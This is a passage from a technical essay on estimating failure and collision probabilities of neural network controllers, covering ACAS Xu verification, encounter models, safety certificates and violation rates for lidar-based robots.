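The hull method gives the narrower interval every time, but ProbStar has the higher lower limit for eight of the nine networks, so it is better at establishing that violations are common. A plain branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine. It always halves the longest side of a box and stops only when no undecided box has a probability above 0.00001, so its failure is weak evidence about the faster algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, which chooses its cuts by estimating how much each would help. The intervals widen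 with more inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the limits was 8 to 65 percentage points with the hull method and 36 to 83 with ProbStar.

The paper's printed wording reverses φ2, making an input unsafe when clear of conflict (COC) scores lowest, but the experiments appear to have used the original property. N₁,₆ is a network for the case where the previous advisory was COC. With a distant, slow intruder and no alert in progress, it should almost always advise COC by giving it the lowest score, so nearly every input would violate the printed property. Both methods, however, put the violation probability for N₁,₆ below 7 percent. The printed condition is probably a mistake about whether the lowest or highest score determines the advisory.

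The input distribution is a bigger problem. The paper justifies Gaussian inputs as the most popular model of noise, but it doesn't give their mean or spread for the ACAS Xu tests. Noise around one measurement would not fill φ2's region, which covers all bearings and headings. A Gaussian wide enough to fill it would not model sensor error, and the paper gives no reason to think it models air traffic, so the figures are best read as a test of the algorithms.

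Under the uniform distribution, sampled violation rates for φ2 are at most 2.8 percent for any network in the family. ProbStar's lower limit on the Gaussian probability of a violation is 3.05 percent for N₃,₁. If both studies used φ2's box, the Gaussian probability for this network is higher than its violation rate, which contradicts the upper-bound claim even if the difference is small.

### Distributions known only in part

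In practice nobody knows the operational distribution exactly. Someone may know that most intruders appear ahead of the aircraft but not how tightly they cluster. A probability box, or p-box, represents this partial knowledge by a lower and an upper cumulative distribution function, and includes every distribution whose cumulative distribution function lies between them. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of a Gaussian whose mean and variance are known only to within intervals.

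Suppose the bearing of intruders in φ2's region is Gaussian around dead ahead, with a standard deviation between 20 and 60 degrees. The share of intruders within 9 degrees of dead ahead is then between 12 and 35 percent. If the violations of N₄,₃ fill 29 percent of that band and the other inputs are uniform, the network's failure probability is between 3.4 and 9.9 percent. Reporting this interval is more honest than reporting either a single figure from a guessed distribution or the violation rate of 1.43 percent.

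To push a p-box through a network, Goubault and Putot replace it with a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals that gives the probability of each but does not specify where in the interval the value lies. Suppose 2 percent of intruders have a bearing within 5 degrees of dead ahead, another 8 percent are within 20 degrees, and the remaining 90 percent are farther out. If the network fails exactly when the bearing is within 9 degrees, the 2 percent certainly fail and the 8 percent may, so the failure probability is between 2 and 10 percent. The method carries each piece through the network as a zonotope, a flat-sided shape that captures the dependence between neurons better than an interval does. Goubault and Putot tested it on ACAS Xu among other benchmarks and report a better balance of tightness and speed than earlier probabilistic methods.

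Limits computed from sets are often too wide, and it is hard to tell how much of the width comes from uncertainty about the inputs and how much from the set-based method. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, instead send a dense covering of samples through the network, with proven error bounds. On ACAS Xu, they used this both as a standalone verifier and to check how conservative the set-based limits are.

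P-boxes for single inputs leave out how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose the violating set is a five-dimensional box whose sides are each about 43 percent of the region's, which gives a violation rate of 1.43 percent, and each input on its own is exactly uniform. If the inputs are independent, the failure probability equals the violation rate. If nothing is known about their dependence, the failure probability can be anything from 0 to about 43 percent, because the five inputs might always enter their bad intervals together. Uniform data on each axis therefore doesn't justify using the violation rate as the failure probability.

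A copula is a function that describes the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) allow both the distributions and the dependence to be uncertain. Their interval belief structures are lists of intervals whose probabilities are known only within limits, and an imprecise copula is a lower and an upper limit on the dependence. They prove that the structure produced by each layer still covers every distribution compatible with the inputs, so the final limits on the probability of a property such as φ2 would be sound.

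The method is theoretical so far and has not been implemented or tested on a network. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of intervals also multiplies at every linear layer. ACAS Xu has 50 neurons per layer, so the method probably can't handle it without heavy simplification. ReLU also makes the result somewhat looser, because it maps all negative values to zero and the method has to merge every interval that might end up there.

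Better methods for vague distributions still require at least a vague distribution. For aircraft, one could be derived from existing statistical models of air traffic. Bak and Tran mention that the developers of the collision avoidance system evaluated it on 1.5 million simulated encounters drawn from such models. The published φ2 figures for uniform and Gaussian inputs do not use them.

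## From a violating input to a collision

Even a correct operational failure probability would measure how often the network's output is wrong, not how often aircraft collide. ACAS Xu decides once per second, and a property such as φ2 covers one decision. One second of a needless weak turn changes the aircraft's course by 1.5 degrees. At 955 feet per second, the aircraft then moves 25 feet sideways each second, or 2,500 feet after 100 seconds, unless another turn corrects it. A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A single wrong second can therefore cause a near mid-air collision, prevent one or change nothing, usually depending on the decisions that follow.

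Some violations cannot affect whether aircraft collide. The aircraft may never enter the violating state. For example, some networks run only after a turn that the system rarely advises in that region. The property may also not describe a danger. φ2 fails when clear of conflict (COC) has the worst of the five scores, but in the simulations below the aircraft follows the advisory with the best score. Swapping the worst score with the second worst would repair every violation of φ2 without changing any flight path.

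A network can also satisfy its properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision if no property covers the decisions that lead to it.

### Violation rates against estimated collisions

The main published evidence that violation rates track harm is the comparison by Corsi and colleagues, in which the collision percentage fell from 14.21 to 0.72 as the violation rate fell from about 50 to about 5 percent. Across the six networks, the correlation coefficient is 0.98. The best-fitting straight line passes almost exactly through the origin and has a slope of 0.27 points of collision percentage per point of violation rate.

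The choice of networks explains part of this. Corsi and colleagues trained a large number of networks with similar rewards and picked six whose violation rates were about ten percentage points apart, down to their best result of 4.8 percent. A spread that wide makes a correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample. With only one network per level, we can't tell how much two networks with the same violation rate differ.

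The collision percentage also counts wrong answers on a list of labelled situations from HorizontalCAS, an open imitation of ACAS Xu, and not collisions in simulated flights. Both columns count wrong single decisions, so a network that turns towards nearby intruders will do badly on both. The correlation shows that the two simple rules behind the violation rate detect much of the same error as a long list of labelled cases, which is useful when labels are scarce. A better test of the link to harm would be to fly a few dozen networks through the same simulated encounters and count near mid-air collisions.

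The same paper has evidence that the violation rate can mislead when rewards differ, because a controller that does nothing useful can have a low rate. Early in training, the robot controllers broke few properties because they had not learned the task and tended to stay still or move around one point. Late in training, the violation rate rose again as they learned shorter and riskier paths.

### One encounter, second by second

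In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues define ten encounters at equal altitude, nine of them with the aircraft on a collision course. In one, the intruder is directly to the left of the ownship and slightly faster, and they would meet after 100 seconds. The table gives the five network inputs over time, first with no turn and then with an assumed response of weak right for 20 seconds followed by clear of conflict.

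| Moment | Distance (ft) | Bearing of intruder | Relative heading | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 43,736 | 90° left | 25° right | 955 | 1,050 |
| after 50 s without a turn | 21,868 | 90° left | 25° right | 955 | 1,050 |
| after 20 s of weak right | 39,884 | 119° left | 5° left | 955 | 1,050 |
| after another 60 s straight ahead | 43,128 | 109° left | 5° left | 955 | 1,050 |

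When two aircraft are on a collision course and neither turns, four of the five inputs stay constant and only the distance shrinks. Sailors use the same principle when they judge that an approaching ship on a constant bearing is going to hit them. The encounter is therefore a straight line in the five-dimensional input space, and it has no volume.

During the 20 seconds of turning, the bearing changes by 29 degrees and the relative heading by 30, so the 20 decisions are spread widely across the input space. The aircraft then fly almost parallel, and over the next minute the bearing changes by only 10 degrees, the distance by 3,200 feet and the other inputs not at all. Three quarters of the decisions fall in this short stretch of the path through the input space.

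A violating set matters in operation in proportion to the total time aircraft spend in it across all encounters. A violating box in the parallel stretch could produce dozens of wrong decisions in a row, while a box of the same volume across the turn might produce one or two. A head-on pair closing at 1,200 feet per second crosses the 300-foot ring of φ3 in a quarter of a second, so three in four such encounters pass through it between two decisions.

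### Searching backwards from the collisions

Bak and Tran searched for every way the ACAS Xu networks could bring two aircraft into a near mid-air collision, rather than for violations of a property. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. Their method works on a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before each decision.

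1. Divide all collision states into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and all combinations of previous advisory and vertical motion, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led into it one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keep the ones where the system would really have given that advisory.
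4. Repeat, second by second, until no earlier states are left or until one lies beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin.
5. If a path reaches such a beginning, replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay is safe, halve one of the rounding steps and try again.

If no path reaches a starting state, the rounded system is proved safe. Across the full input range, the search usually found a real collision for the original networks in under a minute.

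In one case the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is slow and still collides. Slowness alone is a poor explanation, because even at 100 feet per second, an aircraft that has 45 seconds to turn or fly straight can choose between positions thousands of feet apart. In a second, worse case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into the way. In a third, 159 seconds long, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing input jumps from −π to π. These two values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input axis.

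These networks pass some of the standard checks, including φ3, the property for an intruder close ahead and approaching.

Bak and Tran then narrowed the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. A real collision does occur between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, with the ownship flying at 964.1.

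The proof bears directly on φ2, whose region begins at an ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second. Speeds are constant in this model, so every encounter that passes through φ2's region falls under the proof. In the rounded system, under these ideal conditions, no violation of φ2 can contribute to a near mid-air collision, whether the violation rate is 0.15 percent or 2.8 percent. The collisions happen at the other end of the speed axis. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, the mean ownship speed in the collisions was 133 feet per second and the mean intruder speed was 998. (A sentence in their paper has the fast and the slow aircraft the wrong way round.)

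### How often random encounters end badly

In those simulations, Bak and Tran drew the starting distance from just outside the system's range and the other four inputs uniformly from their full ranges. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, an average of 17.07 out of 1.5 million runs ended in a near mid-air collision, or one in 88,000. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million.

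In 150 million simulated runs at equal altitude, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Missing such collisions matters for finding faults, but it probably has little effect on the estimated collision frequency.

Sheikhi and Bak turned the same model into eight tests with a million runs each. In every test they fixed some of the starting values and drew the rest uniformly. They repeated the tests with an intruder that keeps turning at one of the four advisory rates. The table gives collisions at equal altitude as percentages, so 0.0008 percent is eight runs in a million. (Their caption describes the figures as collisions per million runs, which would make most of them impossible fractions.)

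| Test | Drawn at random | Intruder flies straight | Intruder turns steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 0.2333% | 0.0000–1.0607% |
| T2 | both speeds | 0.5963% | 0.1924–0.9920% |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 0.2258% | 0.4785–2.1898% |
| T4 | position, heading | 0.0687% | 0.1725–0.4414% |
| T5 | position, intruder's speed | 0.0258% | 0.1038–0.2597% |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | 0.0022% | 0.1064–0.1680% |
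| T7 | position, both speeds | 0.0004% | 0.0001–0.0940% |
| T8 | all of these | 0.0008% | 0.0411–0.0599% |

The eight collisions in T8 agree with the 11 per million that Bak and Tran's average implies. The collision rate depends strongly on the starting conditions. In T1, T3, T4 and T5, the ownship's speed is fixed between 109 and 133 feet per second, the low speeds at which the networks fail, and the rates are 30 to 290 times higher than in T8. A steadily turning intruder raises the rate in T8 by a factor of 50 to 75.

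A collision rate of this kind is still a violation rate. The property is that a starting state does not lead to a collision, and the rate is the share of the volume of starting states that violates it. Simulating whole encounters shows whether later decisions correct an error and whether the aircraft ever reaches a violating state, but not how often each starting state occurs.

### Proofs for parts of the system

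Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved all ten of their encounters safe, using the same five equal-altitude networks for which Bak and Tran found collisions. The results are compatible because each proof covers only a small patch of starting positions, 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet deep, with fixed speeds and headings. Their model also uses a two-second interval between decisions instead of one second.

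In two of the ten encounters, tiny numerical differences made their two verification tools compute different advisories at one step. The flight paths then separated, in one case by up to about 1,100 feet, but both were safe. Near the border between two advisories, either choice is often acceptable, and a property that allows only one will count the other as a violation.

Irfan and colleagues did both kinds of analysis on their prototype for small drones. For single decisions, they took 36,375 boxes, about 1 percent of the total, and computed each one's robust volume ratio, the share of the box on which network and table agree. The median over the 45 networks was 99.66 percent, but the worst network reached only 67.03 percent, and every network disagreed with the table on some inputs.

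For the closed loop, they divided the space of positions and headings into 34.6 million cells and fixed the ownship's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. A verifier determined which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. From these, they computed which cells an encounter could reach one second later, and repeated this until vertical separation was lost. No collision cell was reachable, and the aircraft were always at least 1,000 feet apart at that point, twice the required distance. An earlier attempt with 6.86 million cells was inconclusive because larger cells make the analysis overestimate which states the system can reach.

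In the same analysis, the lookup table had a smaller proved separation of 781 feet. The network has the better guarantee even though it agrees with the table on only 94.4 percent of states. These figures are lower bounds on the actual separation, so they don't prove that the network is safer. But they show that disagreeing with the table doesn't necessarily bring aircraft closer to a collision.

The guarantee is sensitive to small errors in turn rate. If both aircraft's turn rates can be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the proved separation falls to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it falls to 475 feet, and the proof fails. Real aircraft do not turn that precisely. Irfan and colleagues point out that the proof may fail only because the cells are coarse. For encounters that start at equal altitude, the proof holds up to an error of 0.5 degrees per second, where the proved separation is 820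 feet. All of these results are for a single pair of speeds.

### From verified cells to a collision probability

A proof of this kind treats a collision that needs a hundred unlikely manoeuvres in a row the same as a common one. *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. (Guy Katz, of Reluplex, is a different person.) Its networks, called VerticalCAS, advise climbs and descents from four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. There are nine advisories, with a separate network for each previous advisory.

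They cut the input space into cells and use a verifier to list the set A(c) of advisories that the network could give somewhere in cell c. Cells that contain a near mid-air collision get the probability 1. For every other cell, the probability of an eventual collision is at most

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, such as a gentle climb or a steep one, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that this outcome could lead to. The formula takes the worst advisory and the worst next cell every time, so the result is an upper limit.

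Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network can advise "climb" or "do not climb" within a cell, and that each has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After "climb", the worst next cells for these outcomes have collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 0.033. After "do not climb", they have 0.04, 0.10 and 0.01, for an average of 0.052. The cell gets the larger value, 0.052, even if the network advises against climbing only in a tiny part of it. An error adds to the result only to the extent that its consequences are worse than those of the right advice, which a violation rate does not measure.

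If the cells are too large, the limit on collision probability is too loose to be useful. In a simplified version with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first limit was 1.0. Splitting the cells whose possible next cells differed most lowered it to 0.0305, and splitting by advisory as well lowered it to 0.0268. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For two aircraft in level flight 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, the collision probability is at most 0.0473. From the worst starting state, with both aircraft descending fast, it is at most 0.0605.

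The six percent limit is less alarming than it sounds because it describes the worst starting state in an encounter that is already 40 seconds from a horizontal conflict, and it assumes that the ownship accelerates against its advisory a fifth of the time. The method reports the worst starting state, so it needs no distribution of starting states, but it does need a random model of how aircraft manoeuvre. In the paper's simple model, the intruder accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability each second. Converting the limit into collisions per flight hour would also require knowing how often such encounters begin.

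### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Aviation authorities obtain such frequencies from radar. An encounter model is a statistical description of how two aircraft come close to each other, and a computer can draw as many realistic encounters from it as a study needs. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle et al., 2009) describes the models that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from the recordings of 130 radars across the United States. The laboratory used about 400,000 encounters collected over nine months, while older models had used one or two thousand.

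There are two main kinds of encounter. In correlated encounters, air traffic control usually handles at least one of the aircraft and often intervenes early, so the two flight paths depend on each other. In uncorrelated encounters, pilots fly by sight without such help and come close by chance. Kochenderfer and colleagues built the uncorrelated model from 74,000 flight hours of aircraft flying by sight. The model is a network of conditional probabilities, which gives, for example, the chance of each vertical speed in the next second given the current one, the altitude and the class of airspace. They scored many possible structures against the data. The best one needed 9,296 numbers, while linking every variable to every other would have needed hundreds of thousands. *em overview*, a public guide to the models, also describes later ones for drones and low-altitude traffic.

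In a million encounters drawn from the uncorrelated model, most intruders came from ahead. This agrees with the rough calculation for φ2, in which nearly stationary intruders cluster near dead ahead. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that different airspeeds would change the distribution of directions.

The models are less useful for estimating how often φ2's situations arise. Its intruders fly at no more than 36 knots, the speed of balloons, paragliders and hang gliders. Most of these carry no transponder, so radar data on them is poor. Kochenderfer and colleagues built separate models for them from more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks, many of them uploaded by pilots for competitions. The tracks show how such aircraft fly but not how many are in the air. Anyone estimating how often an aircraft meets φ2's region would have to guess that number, and would also need to identify an unmanned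 aircraft that cruises at 1,145 feet per second.

Engineers summarise the simulations with a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. For TCAS II, the ratio is about 1.6 percent if both pilots follow the advice. The ratio depends on the mix of encounters but not on how often they occur.

The risk ratio for Bak and Tran's uniform encounters can be roughly estimated. If neither aircraft ever turned, an intruder that starts about 62,000 feet away in a random direction would pass within 500 feet in about 0.26 percent of cases, or some 3,900 in 1.5 million. Checking the distance only once a second, as their model does, might miss a fifth of these. With the system, 17 encounters came that close, so the risk ratio is about half a percent, which is excellent.

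The same calculation for test T1 of Sheikhi and Bak gives a very different result. The intruder also starts at a random position around the ownship, but the speeds are fixed at 1,019 feet per second for the intruder and 111 for the ownship. Without the system, between 0.18 and 0.26 percent of runs would end in a near mid-air collision, depending on how often one checks for one. With it, 0.2333 percent do. At these speeds and this heading, the networks appear to prevent almost none of these near-collisions. The half a percent is an average in which such encounters have little weight. Whether they should have more depends on how many slow drones share airspace with fast jets.

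Bak and Tran also object that the risk ratio combines the near mid-air collisions a system fails to prevent with those it causes. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system, and the system prevents 990 of them but causes 6 new ones. The risk ratio is 1.6 percent, from 10 unprevented near-collisions and 6 caused ones. Reports should give the two numbers separately, since a system that causes collisions is harder to justify putting on an aircraft than one that only fails to prevent some.

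Bak and Tran cite earlier encounter-model simulations of the networks, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. That is about nine times higher than under their uniform distribution. The noise and the manoeuvring intruders probably account for part of the difference, but the uniform distribution was still not the cautious choice here.

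### Training on a list of violations

The gap between a decision and its consequences closes if the property itself says where the system goes next. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, work with such properties. A Hamilton–Jacobi safety certificate is a function V of the system's state that marks a set of safe states, those where V is at most 0. It has to meet two conditions:

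- every state with V ≤ 0 satisfies the safety rule, for example that the car is not touching an obstacle;
- from every state with V ≤ 0, the next state also has V ≤ 0.

If both hold everywhere, a system that starts in the set stays in it and is safe forever. A violating input is then a state that already breaks the rule or from which the system can leave the set. One such state does not prove that a collision will follow, but if there are none, no collision can happen. For φ2 and related properties, having no violating inputs does not prove that collisions are impossible.

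A trained network rarely meets the conditions at first. The usual remedy is to search for single violating states by following the network's gradient, retrain on them, and run an exact verifier when the search finds no more. Clement and colleagues instead use the decision-tree method of RF-ProVe to find boxes that together cover a chosen share of the violating set. They draw new training examples from the boxes and check each one exactly, so harmless states in a box waste only a little time. The exact verifier still provides the final proof.

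The table compares the two ways of finding violations on five control tasks, with results averaged over three runs. The certified share is the fraction of truly safe states that the finished certificate covers.

| Task (state variables) | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, listing | Total time, gradient search | Total time, listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum (2) | 96.94% | 97.39% | 219 s | 108 s |
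| unicycle (3) | 94.26% | 94.59% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| model race car (4) | none within 150 min | 61.62% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| cart-pole (4) | 45.94% | 45.02% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| robot arm (6) | 49.02% | 69.87% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Listing was faster on every task and clearly enlarged the certified set for the robot arm. It did not enlarge the set for cart-pole, which Clement and colleagues attribute to curved borders that boxes fit badly. They also tried finding violations by uniform sampling. This worked for the pendulum, but for the robot arm it produced no verified certificate in 5,000 rounds, while listing needed about 2,100. When few violations are left, almost every uniform sample misses them.

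The certificate can also act as a guard while the system runs. Before each command, the guard computes the next state. If V would rise above 0, it replaces the command with that of a simple backup controller. In a realistic simulation of the race car with obstacles, the car collided in all five runs with the ordinary controller, in four with the backup controller alone, and in none with the guard. At 95 percent confidence, no collisions in five runs is still compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45 percent. The guard also took over for 58 percent of the time on average, and braked whenever the car was predicted to leave the certified set, so some of the improvement came from more cautious driving.

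The proof covers less than the simulation because it holds for a learned model of the car, in a corridor of constant width and without the 0.11-second steering delay that the simulation included. The certified share comes from 100,000 states drawn uniformly, so it is a share of the state space's volume. If a car spends most of its time near obstacles, the certificate may cover a much smaller share of the states it visits.

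## Controllers that read many related sensors

The five inputs of ACAS Xu can take almost any combination of values. An intruder's speed, for example, does not depend on its bearing. Many robot controllers also have few inputs, between nine and about twenty, but several of these often come from one laser scanner measuring one scene. These readings depend on each other, so a random point in the input box usually does not match any room a robot would drive through.

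### The arm and the lidar robot

Corsi and colleagues tested the violation rate on both kinds of robot. The network for a commercial robot arm takes nine inputs: the angles of six joints and the three coordinates of the target. It has two outputs per joint, one for a turn of 2 degrees in each direction. Each joint has two properties of the form "if the joint is at its left limit, never turn it further left", which must hold for all positions of the other joints and the target. Each property fixes one input at its limit, so its region is an eight-dimensional slice of the input box.

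The other robot is a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled machine that drives at constant speed. Its lidar measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, which makes the beams 18 degrees apart. The twelfth input is the direction of the target, and the network chooses between turning left, turning right and going straight. It has three properties:

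- if the target is in front and the lidar detects no obstacle, go straight;
- if there is an obstacle close on the left, never turn left;
- if there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right.

Corsi and colleagues show how to write such a property with a simplified robot that has four distance sensors. An obstacle is "close" if it is within 0.07 metres, the smallest distance at which the robot can still escape by turning the other way at top speed. The region contains every input where the sensor on the obstacle's side reads at most 0.07 and the other three read more.

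### One straight wall

Suppose the lidar has a range of one metre and a beam that meets nothing reads 1. The robot stands near a long straight wall. Let d be the distance to the nearest point of the wall and α the bearing of that point. A beam with bearing φ that points towards the wall reads

r(φ) = min(1, d / cos(φ − α)),

and every other beam reads 1. If the robot drives parallel to a wall half a metre to its left, the four leftmost beams read 0.50, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.85, and the other seven read 1.

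Two numbers, d and α, therefore determine all 11 readings. If three neighbouring beams hit the wall, any two of their readings determine the third, because 1/r₁ + 1/r₃ = 1.902/r₂, where 1.902 is twice the cosine of 18 degrees. As d and α vary, the scans trace out a two-dimensional surface in the 11-dimensional box. This surface has no volume, so a uniform draw from the box lands on it with probability zero.

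The violation rate therefore does not show whether a network avoids walls. A network that turns into every wall also fails on scans very close to wall scans, because its outputs change continuously, but these scans can fill so little of the box that the rate barely changes.

Uniform draws don't resemble sensor readings from a corridor. Neighbouring readings in a draw differ by a third of a metre on average. The beam ahead and the five on the right all read above 0.95 in only one draw in 64 million, but they all do so whenever the robot drives along a wall on its left with open space elsewhere.

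A property's wording can also exclude walls. If the rule for four sensors were applied unchanged to 11 beams, only the leftmost reading could be 0.07 or less. A robot driving parallel to a wall 5 centimetres away gets readings of 0.050, 0.053 and 0.062 from its three leftmost beams, so this scan would fall outside the region. The property would then cover posts and corners but hardly any walls.

### Noise, clutter and range limits

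Sensor noise thickens the surface a little. Suppose every reading can be off by up to 0.01, or one centimetre. Two readings fix the wall, and each of the other nine must fall in a strip about 0.02 wide, which gives a volume of 0.02⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any of the 55 pairs of readings could be the pair that fixes the wall, so the noisy wall scans fill at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box. A billion uniform samples would almost certainly include none of them.

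Clutter helps more, because each post or box near the robot adds free quantities, such as its distance and bearing. A scene with 11 or more such quantities can produce scans that fill some volume. Scans from a crowded storeroom are therefore closer to the uniform distribution than scans from an empty corridor, though probably still far from it.

Range limits mostly have the opposite effect. A beam that meets nothing reads exactly 1, so the scan lies on a face of the box, and a face has no volume. This affects every scan of a single straight wall, because the two outermost beams point in opposite directions and the wall cannot meet both. Such scans have nonzero volume only if the property treats a range of readings, such as 0.95 to 1, as "clear", or if the tool counts grid points, which gives the value 1 nonzero weight.

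Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, defend using the whole box. They argue that their robot, which has seven beams and no map, can meet any obstacle configuration and therefore any sensor reading. This is nearly true, since a thin post in each beam could produce almost any scan. That is a good reason to search the whole box for counterexamples, but it doesn't justify giving every scan the same weight.

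Another approach measures volume in the space of the robot's positions. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats the lidar scan as a function of the robot's pose (its position and heading). It divides a known room into pieces on each of which this function is affine, and computes the starting states from which the robot is certain not to collide. A share of poses is easy to interpret, and every scan it covers is possible in that room. But this approach requires a floor plan, which a robot built for unknown rooms does not have.

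The region can also be small and close to a real scan. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) train navigation networks with 22 inputs. After each collision in training, they take the state just before it and form a box from intervals of width 0.05 around each input. Some later training episodes start inside these boxes. A uniform distribution over one box resembles independent sensor noise of a few centimetres, which is far more realistic than a uniform distribution over all scans.

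Marzari and colleagues computed violation rates in three such boxes for four training algorithms, each with and without the extra restarts. The rates ranged from 0 to 1 percent, and were lower with restarts in 10 of the 12 comparisons, for example 0.22 against 0.59 percent. They call these rates collision probabilities, which is correct only for a robot already in the situation the box describes, and only if every violation leads to a collision. The comparison favours their method because the boxes came from the training runs of the networks with restarts.

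### Why the arm suffers less

The joints of a robot arm move independently, so the arm can reach any combination of angles within their limits, except those in which it would hit itself. The target can also be anywhere in its box. A uniform draw is therefore nearly always a possible state, as it is for ACAS Xu.

The inputs are still not independent in use. A successful arm moves its gripper to the target, and the six joint angles determine where the gripper is, so at the end of every movement the nine inputs lie close to a six-dimensional surface. The uniform distribution describes the start of a movement much better than its end, where a slow arm may spend much of its time. A well-trained arm may rarely bring a joint to its limit, and the violation rate doesn't measure how often it does.

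### Rates during training

For both robots, Corsi and colleagues plotted the success rate during training against the safe rate (100 percent minus the violation rate). The two rise together only in the middle of training, after an early phase in which the robots hardly move and before a last phase in which they take riskier paths. In the last phase, the violation rate becomes unstable, and networks with the same success rate have clearly different violation rates.

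A success rate therefore can't replace a violation rate in choosing between networks. When Marzari and colleagues tested ε-ProVe, they used a million random inputs to estimate the violation rates of three navigation networks with 22 inputs, and got about 32, 0 and 44 percent for properties of the same kind. Amir and colleagues kept 780 networks, all with success rates of at least 96 percent, and used a verifier to rule out those that could collide or get stuck. In one of the failures, the robot alternates between left and right turns forever. Neither turn is necessarily a mistake on its own, so a violation rate for single decisions would miss the loop.

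### The adversarial rate

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the same ratio the "adversarial rate". An input counts as adversarial if it breaks a property, whether or not anyone planted it. They extend the violation rate by dividing the input space into small regions, computing a rate for each and drawing the results as a heat map. They also start the robot close to violating inputs and measure how often it collides, which they call the adversarial collision rate.

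The method was developed on a small grid game with eight inputs. The agent knows which cell it is in but receives a noisy position within it, and the heat map has one rate per cell. The adversarial rates clearly overstated the danger in this game. The 25 networks had rates of 0.05 to 0.09 percent, but each took about 120,000 actions without a collision. If violating inputs were as common in play as under the uniform distribution, each network should have collided 60 to 110 times. Even if only a tenth of the actions took place next to an obstacle, each should have collided six to eleven times.

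The second test uses a wheeled robot with 15 lidar readings and two inputs for the target. The table shows the five networks that Corsi and colleagues trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Network | Success rate | Collision rate | Adversarial rate | Collision rate when starting near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% | 1.4% | 23% |
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
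| 2 | 94% | 2% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 2.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 0.8% | 19% |

Starting a network near one of its own violating inputs makes a collision roughly 10 to 20 times more likely. When Corsi and colleagues started the other four networks near the violating inputs of network 0, those networks collided in only 1 to 3 percent of runs, about as often as usual. The violating inputs therefore reflect weaknesses of the particular network, not just difficult places to start.

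In this table, the adversarial rate hardly predicts how often a network collides. The network with the highest adversarial rate collides about as often as the one with half that rate, and the collision rates are too imprecise to rank five networks this similar. Four networks trained with another algorithm, TD3, had a wider spread of adversarial rates, from 1.0 to 6.5 percent. Their collision rate near violating inputs rose with the adversarial rate, from 12 to 34 percent, but their ordinary collision rate was 1 percent for three of them and 2 percent for the fourth.

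The heat maps for the grid game vary with a network's random starting weights and change during training, even between snapshots 20 episodes apart. Corsi and colleagues conclude that retraining on one violating region may just move the violations elsewhere, which is a fair objection to the method of restarting near past collisions. Larger networks had higher violation rates. On the navigation task, the average rose from 1.69 percent for two layers of 32 neurons to 4.59 percent for six layers of 256. The type of activation function made no consistent difference.

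### When a ranking reverses

Comparing networks on the same region is a modest use of the violation rate, because it needs no probability. It also has some support from the collision avoidance networks whose wrong answers fell as their violation rates fell. But the ranking can reverse under realistic inputs. The failure probability is the violation rate r multiplied by the average density ratio w̄ on the violating set. If network A has the lower violation rate, it is still the more dangerous one whenever

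w̄_A / w̄_B > r_B / r_A.

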